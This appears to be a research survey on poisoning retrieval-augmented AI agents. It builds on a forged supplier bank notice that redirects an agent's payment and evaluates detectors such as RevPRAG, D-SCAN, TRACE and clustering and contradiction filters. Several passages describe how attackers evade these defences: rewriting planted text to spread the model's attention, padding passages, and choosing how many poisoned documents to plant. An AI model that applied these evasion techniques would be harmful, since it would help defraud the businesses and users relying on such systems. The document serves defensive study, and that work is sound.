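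Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction test makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are poisoned (the honest-majority assumption), the largest set of documents that do not contradict each other contains exactly the genuine ones. If the test is imperfect, their theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents be poisoned, and it also limits the test's errors. With two poisoned documents out of ten, the test would have to report a false contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 6% of the time. The model they use scores about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores can be compared only roughly with the 6% limit, because they do not measure quite the same thing and the theorem applies only when the number of documents is large enough.

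The theorem also assumes that poisoned and genuine documents will usually contradict each other. The researchers argue that a targeted attack has to change the answer, so its documents must differ from the rest. This argument works well for a question with one right answer, such as where to pay Harrow, but less well for a planted recommendation, because two documents can praise different restaurants without contradicting each other.

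### Five passages, with one forgery and then three

The Harrow search can show how the two types of filter behave. Suppose it returns five passages in each of two cases. In the first, they are the forged notice, the contract, two old remittance letters and a genuine supplier statement. In the second, the fraudster has planted two more letters confirming the change of bank, and the search returns the three forgeries, the contract and one old remittance letter. All the genuine documents give the old account.

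Harrow's clerk wrote both old remittance letters from the same template, with different dates and amounts. A clustering filter like TrustRAG's first stage puts them in one group and the other three passages in another. The filter removes the letters because they share most of their wording, and it keeps the forged notice because no other passage resembles it closely. If the letters had been worded differently, the filter might have removed nothing, and the notice would still be there.

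The contradiction filter gets four answers with the old account and one with the new. It links the notice to each of the other four passages. The four genuine passages are the largest set with no links between them, so the filter removes the notice.

Now suppose the fraudster used a language model to write three similar forgeries. The clustering filter groups them and removes them, leaving the contract and the genuine letter. RAGDefender can reach the same result. The smaller group has two members, so n = 2, and if the three forgeries share the key terms, N = 5 − 2 = 3. The three most similar pairs are the three pairs of forgeries, so the filter removes all three forgeries.

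The contradiction filter links each forgery to each genuine document, which gives six links. The largest set of documents with no links between them is now the three forgeries, so the filter keeps those and removes the contract and the genuine letter. This leaves the agent worse off than it would be without the filter, because it sees no evidence for the old account.

| | One forgery, four genuine | Three forgeries, two genuine |
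|---|---|---|
| Clustering filter | Removes two genuine letters, keeps the forgery | Removes all three forgeries |
| Contradiction filter | Removes the forgery | Removes both genuine documents |

Running the clustering filter first and the contradiction filter second would solve both cases. In the first, the contract and the supplier statement would outnumber the notice once the clustering filter had removed the two letters. But the original Harrow search returned no supplier statement, so removing the letters would leave only the notice and the contract. The contradiction filter would then face a tie and choose whichever document ranked higher.

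The combination also fails if the fraudster writes three forgeries in different styles. The forgeries might then be no more alike than the genuine documents, so the clustering filter would miss them and they would win the vote. Clustering can therefore work without an honest majority only when the poisoned documents are noticeably more alike than the genuine ones. Otherwise, a method that compares documents can only count how many support each answer.

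Counting how many documents agree is unreliable even without forgeries. If Harrow really has changed banks, the contradiction filter would remove a genuine notice because it would be the only document with the new account, against four with the old one. The filter also counts documents instead of independent sources, so three letters from one fraudster count as much as letters from three different people.

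Genuine texts aren't always the majority. PoisonedRAG's planted texts usually outnumber them, and a contradiction filter is much better suited to CorruptRAG, which plants only one text. Retrieving more documents, as RAGuard does, can restore the genuine majority, since five planted texts are most of a set of six but only a third of a set of 15. However, Cheng and colleagues found that most of their questions had no more than five relevant genuine texts, and accuracy began to fall when they planted more than seven texts per question. Irrelevant documents don't help a contradiction filter. A letter about late deliveries, for example, contradicts neither the genuine account number nor the forged one, so it fits equally well with either set.

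### What can run before anyone asks a question

Some of these signals depend only on the document, so the system can compute them once, when the document enters the corpus. Others need the question or the rest of the retrieved set. Kumar and Sahaym timed most of the filters on the same desktop processor:

| Filter | Can it run at ingestion? | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes | 503 ms |
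| RAGuard | The comparison of halves can, the similarity test cannot | 487 ms |
| Embedding outlier score | Yes, given a set of clean documents | 0.4 ms, for a related score |
| TrustRAG, first stage | No | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender | No | 19 ms |
| Contradiction graph | No | 7,258 ms |

GMTP needs the question too, because it measures how much each word affects a document's similarity to that question. San Kim and colleagues report that, on their graphics processors, it adds about 20% less delay than a perplexity filter. Kim, Lee and Koo measured an average of 774 milliseconds for RAGDefender. The table lists 19 milliseconds, and the difference is probably partly because they used a larger embedding model.

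The perplexity figures matter less than they seem to, because a document's perplexity doesn't change from one question to the next. A system can store it at ingestion and have almost nothing left to compute at query time. A contradiction filter has to run at query time, because its result depends on which documents are retrieved together and what the model has to answer from them. A seven-second delay is long for a chatbot's reply but hardly matters for a bank transfer.

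Clustering can run before a query if it covers the whole corpus. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) does this with K-means and excludes documents too close to the centre of a cluster. In a business archive, this might remove many legitimate documents, since companies produce similar invoices and remittance letters from templates.

Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried another way to test documents without knowing the targeted question. A model summarises a set of five documents, and a statistical test checks whether the summary, or the model's internal values while writing it, differs from those for clean sets. In a small study with PoisonedRAG texts, the test missed 19.5% of the poisoned sets, the same share as when the model received the question. But the test used clean documents on the same subject for comparison, and Levi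 did not measure how often it wrongly flags clean sets.

### Traces of how the poison was made

The notice in the Harrow case is hard for all of these filters to catch because the fraudster doesn't need to do anything unusual. The text is fluent, its subject is enough to get it retrieved, and there is only one copy. The contradiction filter removes it when most of the documents are genuine, but it would remove a genuine notice for the same reason.

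Filters can also flag texts that are true. Suppose someone at Harrow used PoisonedRAG's method to spread the company's correct account number, with five similar texts and a string of optimised words in each. Perplexity, GMTP and the clustering filters would probably flag those texts, because they detect traces of how a text was made, or how copies cluster and conflict with other documents, rather than whether a claim is true.

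## Can the model's internal signals reveal poison before it answers?

A filter that examines only the text finds nothing unusual in the Harrow notice. But the notice can redirect the payment only by changing what the model computes, and that change might be easier to detect than anything in its wording. Whoever runs the model can record its computations as it processes the documents, and several research groups have looked for signs of poison in such records.

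Methods that look for poison in a model's internal signals use two kinds of record, activations and attention weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To compute a token's activations, the model takes in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights record how much comes from each. For example, when the model writes an account number into a payment plan, the weights show how much information came from each word of the notice, the contract and the two old letters.

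### Activations before the first word

*RevPRAG* examines the activations at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything.

To train the detector, the researchers poisoned RAG systems using PoisonedRAG and two other attacks. They recorded the activations at every layer in two situations. In one, the model received accurate documents and answered correctly. In the other, it received poisoned documents and gave the attacker's answer. They then trained a small neural network to convert each recording into an embedding, so that recordings from the same situation lie close together. The network learns from triplets of recordings, and its training minimises this loss:

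loss = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here a is one recording, p is another of the same class, n is one of the other class, d is the distance between two embeddings, and m is a fixed margin. If m is 1 and a is 2 away from p and 2.5 away from n, the loss is 0.5. Training adjusts the network until n is at least 1 farther from a than p is. To classify a new case, RevPRAG compares it with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the nearest one, which takes about two milliseconds.

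RevPRAG caught about 98% of poisoned answers on average across five models, from GPT2-XL, released in 2019, to Llama 3 8B. Its false-positive rate was close to 1% in most tests, but reached 6% and 7% for two models on HotpotQA. When only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, it still caught 97 to 99% of poisoned answers.

RevPRAG has only two classes, correct answers and successfully poisoned ones, so it would give a hallucinated answer the label of the nearest example. It would label an answer the same way when the retrieval contains poison that the model ignores.

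RevPRAG may be detecting conflict with what the model learned in training, rather than poison. In most of the tests, correct answers probably agreed with that knowledge and poisoned ones contradicted it, as when a document claims that Fuji is the world's highest mountain. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) swapped the names in ordinary passages for others of the same type, and found that a model's activations differ clearly between text that matches its knowledge and text that conflicts with it. If RevPRAG relies on this difference, it would be of little use for the Harrow payment, because the model learned nothing about Harrow's account in training for the notice to contradict. It might also flag accurate news that the model had not yet learned.

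### Attention that collapses onto one document

D-SCAN, the detector that Ren and colleagues built after finding that poisoned answers can look unusually confident, uses attention instead. It first computes how much attention each document receives for its length:

density(Dₖ) = (1/Lₖ) × Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ, for t = 1 to T and every token j in Dₖ

Lₖ is the number of tokens in document k, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and αₜⱼ is the attention weight from answer token t to document token j. D-SCAN then converts the densities into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those shares:

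wₖ = density(Dₖ) / Σᵢ density(Dᵢ)

H = −Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ

If five documents each get a 0.2 share of the attention, the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five documents. If one gets 0.8 and the other four get 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.78. Ren and colleagues found that poisoned retrievals had lower entropy on average, because the planted documents took a disproportionate share of the attention. They call this attention collapse. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and other measures of how attention is spread over documents and tokens into a linear classifier.

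D-SCAN adds up attention from the answer's tokens, so it can't run until the model has drafted an answer. It can still check a drafted payment before the agent sends it.

The test used three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. With ten drafts per question, D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.93 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue. With a single draft, the figures were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. Ren and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many clean answers an operator would have to inspect.

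Ren and colleagues also reran RevPRAG on the same questions and measured an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.75, much lower than its original results imply. In the original test on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, RevPRAG caught 97.3% of poisoned answers at a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.973 × (1 − 0.017), or about 0.96. One likely reason for the drop is that the rerun included attacks that had failed to change the answer, while RevPRAG's own data contained only successful ones. Ren and colleagues were also comparing RevPRAG with their own method, and may have tuned RevPRAG less carefully.

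A language model used as the detector, with no special training, sometimes worked better than RevPRAG. Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85, but larger models did worse, and Qwen3-30B was barely better than chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that more training to follow instructions may make models rely more on the retrieved text.

### The length of the poisoned passages

The main criticism of D-SCAN's results is that the poisoned passages in its test data could be identified by their length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages were all 100 words long, while the poisoned ones had 119 to 162 words. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999, so a rule that flagged every passage of more than 100 words would have beaten D-SCAN on its own test.

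This doesn't prove that D-SCAN relies on length, but length could affect its features. Length appears directly in the density formula, and longer passages give the model more tokens to spread its attention over. A classifier trained on such data can learn these effects of length along with any real effect of the poison.

The researchers' other results don't settle how much of D-SCAN's detection depends on passage length. D-SCAN still detected poison when the attack had failed to change the answer, which they take as evidence that attention collapse is a property of poisoned documents in general. A difference in length would produce the same result, because a passage is equally long whether or not it changes the answer. But detection was better for successful attacks, which length alone would not explain. Measuring the effect of length would require running D-SCAN again on passages trimmed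 or padded to the same length.

The same problem affects every detector in the comparison, including the rerun of RevPRAG. Kumar and Sahaym could not determine how the researchers had assembled the poisoned text for RevPRAG's original test, because there was no public code.

### When an honest document gets the attention

Even when passages are the same length, one document may receive most of the attention for a good reason. Suppose the Harrow search returns the contract and four letters about late deliveries. Only the contract contains an account number, so a correct answer should depend almost entirely on the contract. If the contract received 0.8 of the attention and each letter 0.05, the entropy would be 0.78, the same as in the poisoned example above.

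D-SCAN's test probably understates this problem. Its questions require facts from several documents, so a correct answer should spread attention over more than one of them. A question about where to pay a supplier usually needs only one fact.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its attention-variance filter. The filter assumes that most of the retrieved passages are genuine, that the genuine passages agree on the answer, and that at least two of them support it. If very few genuine passages contain the answer, they may attract high attention, and the filter may remove them. A genuine change of bank breaks these assumptions, so this filter could remove a genuine notice, just as a contradiction filter would.

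The filter scores each passage by how much attention it receives from the answer's tokens. It can count every token in the passage or only the five or ten that receive the most attention. It converts the scores into percentages of the total and computes their variance. If the variance exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and repeats the process if it is allowed to remove more.

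If attention is spread evenly across ten passages, each receives 10% and the variance is 0. If one passage receives 25% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 25, just below the threshold. At 26%, the variance is about 28, which is above the threshold. So a passage must receive roughly a quarter of the attention before the filter removes it. The researchers set the threshold one standard deviation above the average for clean retrievals, so some clean retrievals will exceed it. They accept this because losing one genuine passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the filter's reported false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%.

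In the main tests, one of ten passages was poisoned. With Mistral-7B and multiple-choice questions about the news, the filter reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 30% to about 8% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 62% to 74%. Other combinations did worse. With a small DeepSeek model and one version of the filter, the attack's success rate rose from 17% to 20%.

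Choudhary and colleagues also gave the method an easier task, in which it received a clean and a poisoned retrieval for the same question and had to pick the poisoned one. Among attacks that had worked, it picked correctly 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The Harrow agent would have only one retrieval, with no clean version to compare it with.

Length may have helped here too. The researchers had repeated the false content in each PoisonedRAG passage, which made it about twice as long as a clean one. They argue that length does not explain their results, but the identification rates suggest that it contributed. These are averages over four open-weight models and three sets of questions:

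| Tokens counted in each passage | PoisonedRAG passages, about twice as long as clean ones | Injected instructions, similar in length or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 81% |
| The five with the most attention | 67% | 86% |

A long passage has an advantage only if the filter counts all its tokens. When the filter counted just five tokens, accuracy fell by 15 points for the doubled passages but rose slightly for the injected instructions, which had no extra length. Repetition itself could also matter, because stating the false answer twice gives the model more tokens to copy from.

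An attacker who knows about the filter can also try to spread the model's attention more evenly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly rewrites a planted passage to reduce the variance in attention while still producing the false answer. These passages succeeded in 22% of cases on average and up to 35%. The attacker needs a copy of the model and the exact genuine passages the model will receive, and the program can take almost three hours per question. The success rates are rough because the tests covered only 20 questions from each set.

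### Influence measured before the answer

TRACE, from Chen and colleagues, does not need a drafted answer. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved documents pushes the model towards starting an answer at all:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and y is a stock opening, "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means a small change to xᵢ would greatly change the probability of that opening. For each document, TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and looks for phrases that recur in several documents. It then replaces the stock opening with each recurring phrase and measures influence again. If the same tokens still stand out in enough documents, it raises an alarm.

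The balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four of the five documents in the first step and in three in the second. It caught 88% of poisoned retrievals with a 13% false-positive rate. Requiring four documents in both steps lowers the false-positive rate to 8% but catches fewer poisoned retrievals. A looser setting, with three documents in the first step and two in the second, caught at least 95% for the three models in a comparison with another tool. An operator therefore has to choose between the highest detection rate and the lowest false-positive rate.

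An alarm from TRACE is more informative than a score because it includes the phrase that triggered it. In the balanced setting, that phrase contained part of the attacker's answer for about 81% of the poisoned retrievals. If the phrase included a forged account number, a security team could search the whole corpus for that number.

TRACE cannot catch the Harrow notice, however, because the new account number appears in only one document. The old number appears in the contract and both letters, so with the looser setting, TRACE could flag Harrow's genuine account. Chen and colleagues say that single-document poisoning is outside the method's scope, and recommend using TRACE as a first screen rather than to block documents automatically.

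### Who can run these checks

All four detectors need access to the model's internals, which a company usually has only if it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

| Detector | What it needs from the model | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Activations | Before the first word |
| D-SCAN | Attention weights | After a draft |
| Attention-variance filter | Attention weights | After a draft |
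| TRACE | Gradients | Before the first word |

Companies that build models can run such checks for their customers, and some already do so for other threats. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, takes much less compute than having a second model read the text, because it reuses values the first model already computes.

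A company without access to its model's internals could run a second, open model on the same documents. Choudhary and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, using attention weights from Mistral-7B. On short-answer questions about the news, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 27% to 9%, and the share of correct answers without any attack fell from 70% to 63%. But these signals come from the open model, and the model that makes the payment may respond to the notice differently.

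Except for GPT-4o, the models in these poisoning tests were small, and most date from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues did include a 2026 model, Qwen-3.5-4B, on which TRACE took about nine seconds per question instead of about one. All four detectors were built for systems that answer questions, and their published tests don't include an agent that can make a payment.

### Agents and the models of 2026

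Researchers have tested recent agents' internal signals for signs of hidden instructions, rather than false facts. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open-weight models, the largest of which was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. Just before each reply, a linear probe used a weighted sum of the model's activations to estimate whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction.

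The probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on applications, attacks and system prompts they had not seen in training. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose each model's best layer. They also found that a probe on the small Qwen3-8B could check transcripts from other models about as well as those models' own probes, which would help companies that rent their models.

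The signal was present even when the agent went on to obey the instruction, so Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning. In a difficult set of tests, the warning reduced the attack's success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 35% to zero.

However, these probes may have learned more than the presence of an instruction. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier on seven simple statistics, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. The classifier had no access to the model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. They also report that *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a web agent that uses both screenshots and text, where such data separated the two classes perfectly.

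Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. At its default threshold, a probe trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments across six models. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding both kinds of example to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the improved probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in applications absent from its training data. D-SCAN's test had no comparable control for length. Adding clean examples that differ from the poisoned ones only in the poison would probably work there too.

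Even a perfect probe of this type would not flag the Harrow notice, which contains no injected instruction. At most, it contains a request for the customer to use the new account for future payments. The improved probe flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for human readers, so it might flag the notice by mistake, but it would be just as likely to flag a genuine notice.

Probes that detect incorrect actions are closer to what the Harrow agent needs. Earlier researchers have trained such probes to recognise ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering a wrong value. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) calls it an open question whether they still work when an attacker is involved. The Harrow payment would be a hard case, because the agent chooses the right tool and correctly copies the account number from a document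 it has no reason to doubt.

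## Do the reported detection rates hold up outside the original tests?

A detector can score well because of how researchers wrote the poison in its test. D-SCAN's poisoned passages were longer than its clean ones, and a classifier given only seven statistics about a conversation was good at spotting hidden instructions. Kumar and Sahaym looked for such shortcuts in published tests of poisoning filters and found that a common one comes from the code for PoisonedRAG, the attack many of these tests use.

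### Poison that repeats the question

The program that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG copies the target question, word for word, to the start of every planted passage. The copied question helps the passage reach the top results, but it also makes the passage easier to detect, since genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question. The equivalent in the Harrow case would be the forged notice opening with the agent's search query.

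Zou and colleagues also published an archive of the passages without the question. Two research teams can therefore both say they tested a filter on PoisonedRAG even though they used different text.

Kumar and Sahaym tested the effect of this difference. They ran several filters on the passages for Natural Questions with the question included, then deleted the question and ran the filters again, changing nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% of the originals, so the deletion only slightly weakened the attack at the retrieval stage.

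| Filter | Question in the poison (miss rate / false-positive rate) | Question deleted (miss rate / false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Contradiction graph | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% |
| Search for the exact question | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

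RAGuard declined the most, with its AUROC falling from 0.953 to 0.758 and the share of poison it missed rising from about a fifth to about three quarters. The last row of the table is a one-line rule that the researchers added for comparison, which flags any document that contains the question. On the original passages, no published filter in the table had a better combination of error rates.

In both conditions, the contradiction graph missed most of the poisoned passages and flagged more than a third of the clean documents. The five passages planted for each question agree with one another, so they probably often formed the largest group without contradictions, as the three forgeries did in the Harrow example.

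Deleting the question from the poisoned text does not show that RAGuard's published results depended on its presence. Cheng and colleagues reported a 4% miss rate on the same corpus but released no code, and Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether the poisoned text Cheng's team used contained the question.

### What 21 published tests used

The researchers then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poisoned text that contained the question. Another five used poisoned text that didn't contain the question but had a different giveaway, either an unusual length or a fragment repeated two to ten times. These five include the evaluations of D-SCAN and the attention-variance filter. Two evaluations had neither problem, and the other six didn't publish enough detail to tell.

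Twelve of the 21 papers gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. Only one reported any measure of ranking, such as AUROC. Three included a test with the question removed, but reported only how often the attack then succeeded, not how many clean documents the filter flagged.

Nobody can tell from a good result on such a test whether the filter detects anything besides the giveaway. Kumar and Sahaym propose that, before running any filter, researchers check how often the poison contains the target question and how much of the poison has a word count between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean documents.

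### Filters that compare documents

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better than RAGuard when the question was removed from the poisoned documents, because they look for documents that resemble one another. PoisonedRAG plants five documents that make the same false claim, and these remain similar without the question.

Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of most filters, but for TrustRAG and RAGDefender they also ran the released code. They first gave each of these two filters five clean and five poisoned passages per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it, and RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%.

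A filter usually sees only what the retriever returns. When the researchers passed on the top five results, an average of 4.79 were poisoned documents that contained the question. TrustRAG removed 99% of these, but on 84 of 100 questions it left the model with no documents. An agent looking for Harrow's account number would then have been protected from the forgeries but unable to find the number.

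When the poisoned passages did not include the question, an average of 2.4 of them reached the top five results. TrustRAG removed 85% of those, leaving an average of 0.36 per question, and RAGDefender removed 60%, leaving 0.97. Even one poisoned passage can be enough for an attack to succeed, since attacks that plant a single text have worked.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The audit's title, *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, refers to a problem with AUROC, which can stay perfect even when a detector misses every poisoned document. Suppose a detector has learned that short documents are suspicious, and it flags anything that scores above 0.5. Two short poisoned documents score 0.98 and 0.95, and eight clean ones all score below 0.02. The attacker then pads the poisoned documents to a normal length, and their scores fall to 0.08 and 0.06. Both still score higher than every clean document,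 so the AUROC is still 1. But the detector now flags neither, so the miss rate has gone from 0 to 100%.

Kumar and Sahaym got nearly this result with a scorer they trained themselves. On a corpus of medical abstracts, the poisoned passages were all shorter than the normal range, and the scorer detected all of them. They then lengthened the poisoned passages with ordinary words in random order. The scorer's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its usual threshold, and 94% of all the planted passages reached the model.

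Lowering the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. An operator can set such a threshold without examples of the new poison, because doing so requires only clean documents.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the ranking itself fails. When the researchers removed the question and corrected the length, the scorer's AUROC on the medical corpus fell to chance (0.503). That version of the attack was weaker, though, because the retriever returned only 18% of the poison. With the question removed, RAGuard had a similar problem on Natural Questions. Even with a threshold set for 5% false positives, it would have missed 79.6% of the poison.

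The most striking figures for a surviving ranking therefore come from the researchers' own scorer and depend on how it works. When they trained a set of decision trees on the same features, it missed none of the padded passages. Leaving document length out of the original scorer also solved most of the problem. But TrustRAG's first stage, which doesn't use document length, went from missing none of the medical poison to missing 82.7% of it after the same padding, perhaps because the random words made the passages less alike.

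Which giveaway matters depends on the corpus. On the medical corpus, deleting the question raised the miss rate of the researchers' scorer by 0.9 percentage points, while correcting the length raised it by 98.3 points. On the financial corpus, the increases were 42.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. A team that tried only one of these changes could wrongly conclude that its filter was robust.

Padding can also change a passage's perplexity. An early draft of the audit led with the finding that a perplexity filter failed on padded poison. The padding consisted of fluent sentences, which lowered the average perplexity of the whole passage. When the researchers used random words instead, the filter caught everything, so they withdrew the finding as evidence about length.

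### How far the audit's results apply

The audit is small. It used four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, one retriever and 40 test questions per corpus, while many studies in this field use millions of documents. For three of the corpora, the researchers generated the poison from published templates. The experiment with the deleted question is the strongest part of the audit because it uses passages that the attack's developers wrote.

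The researchers tested their own copies of most of the filters, and these may not perform like the originals. In an earlier draft, a filter called DRS appeared to block most clean documents because the researchers had calibrated their copy on too few documents. After they corrected it, the false-positive rate on the medical corpus fell from 94.5% to 3.5%.

The two checks on a test set are also a poor guide to how well any one filter will work. They pointed in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the checks show which corpora will make detection look easy, and they base that claim on four corpora. They also never tested whether the filters can tell poison from a legitimate correction, the distinction the Harrow payment depends on.

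### Wrong answers that a defence adds

Most studies measure a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong argue in *Prevented is Not Protected* that this hides what happens to individual answers. For each question, they saved four answers from the same model: with clean documents and with poisoned ones, each with and without the defence. They then counted the poisoned questions on which the defence removed the attacker's answer and those on which it made that answer appear:

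net reduction = answers prevented − answers introduced

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses without a defence. A version of TrustRAG with both its stages prevented 20 of these, but the attacker's answer appeared in 20 other responses, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented cases would give the false impression that TrustRAG had reduced successful attacks by a third.

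These counts came from a simple text match, so the researchers also read all 40 responses that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented failures but only six of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG had therefore prevented more failures than it caused.

Dahal and Xiong then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives the number of responses out of 100, first by text match and then by the judge. They adapted KeywordAgg from a defence called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each passage separately and combines keywords from the answers. The "cautious prompt" adds an instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence.

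| Defence | HotpotQA, one poisoned passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 | 64 / 42 | 92 / 59 |
| TrustRAG | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 | 46 / 7 | 14 / 2 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 | 42 / 20 | 82 / 47 |
| Cautious prompt | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 | 70 / 55 | 92 / 65 |

On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, KeywordAgg looks slightly better than TrustRAG when responses are scored by text match, but clearly worse when the judge scores the same responses. The scoring rule alone changes which defence appears better.

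When one passage was poisoned, the cautious prompt did worse than no defence on both corpora and by both measures. A company might well add such an instruction to its agent, assuming it could do no harm. These results come from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow the instruction better.

The judge isn't fully reliable either. In most of the one-passage tests, it gave no definite answer for roughly a tenth of the responses. When the researchers compared it with human readers on 95 responses, it gave no definite answer for 26 and agreed with the readers on 64 of the other 69. It also couldn't establish whether TrustRAG preserves useful answers when there is no attack. In that test, it gave no definite answer for 147 of 200 responses on HotpotQA.

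How a program saves its output can change the result. An early version of the software that Dahal and Xiong used kept only the first line of each KeywordAgg response. Text matching found the attacker's answer in 23 of 100 HotpotQA responses with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. When Dahal and Xiong recovered the full responses, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

### One poisoned passage or five

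Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use only the retriever's similarity scores. One measures the gap between scores within the retrieved set and makes the system decline to answer when the gap is unusually large. They set its threshold on clean searches to give a false-positive rate of about 1%.

| Corpus | Attacks caught, one poisoned passage | Attacks caught, five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
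| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The counts include only cases where the attacker's answer appeared in the response. On HotpotQA, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage to 0.46 with five.

A single planted passage creates the gap by matching the question much better than the genuine passages do. On HotpotQA, five planted passages filled all five places in every search, leaving no genuine passage for contrast. Even with thresholds lowered to allow 20% false positives, none of the six detectors caught more than 4 of the 96 attacks. The result was similar with a different language model, where the gap detector caught 78 of 80 attacks that planted one passage and none of the 100 that planted five.

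Another detector, which uses the lowest similarity score in the set, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, meaning it ranked every poisoned search as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have produced a perfect score on this attack, but the researchers did not reverse it because that would have meant tuning the detector to the attack after seeing the results.

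An attacker can choose how many passages to plant. Clustering filters have the opposite weakness, since they need several similar passages, so a company could run both types. Together they might detect attacks that plant one passage and attacks that plant five, though neither study tested the combination. The Harrow notice could still get through, because the gap detector needs a planted passage that matches the query unusually well, and a forged letter modelled on Harrow's genuine letters may match the query only about as well as those do.

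The researchers ran the same defences on their split-knowledge attack, in which a planted passage is meant to mislead only when combined with a true one. Of the seven successes that needed both passages, the gap detector caught two. TrustRAG stopped six but, counted by text match, introduced 20 new responses with the attacker's answer elsewhere, raising the total from 27 to 37. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, none of the successful attempts needed both passages, so this type of attack remains rare and few results describe it.

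### Attacks written to look natural

The older attacks leave traces partly because their developers weren't trying to avoid filters. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) presents an attack that plants one document per question and limits how oddly the text can read. On the Natural Questions dataset, the retriever ranked the planted document in its top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the system endorsed the attacker's answer on 57.5%, as scored by a judge model. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, versus 28.4 for clean ones.

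Qian then measured how many poisoned documents four detectors caught. Ten people with experience in language research also rated a sample of documents for suspiciousness:

| Detector | PoisonedRAG caught | Qian's attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Simplified copy of RAGuard | 52.3% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9% | 31.6% |
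| Human raters | 56.7% | 14.7% |

The perplexity filter did little better than flagging documents at random. Its threshold of 50 lies just above the 95th percentile for clean documents, so it would flag nearly 5% of them. The human raters flagged 14.7% of poisoned documents and 7.3% of clean ones, but with 150 documents of each type, that difference could be chance. Qian gives no false-positive rates for the other three detectors, so their results are hard to judge.

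A perplexity filter caught 78.6% of the PoisonedRAG passages in Qian's test, but Kumar and Sahaym's audit found that one missed every PoisonedRAG passage on the same corpus. The audit used the readable version of the passages. Those in Qian's test had an average perplexity of 413, so they were probably the version with optimised words.

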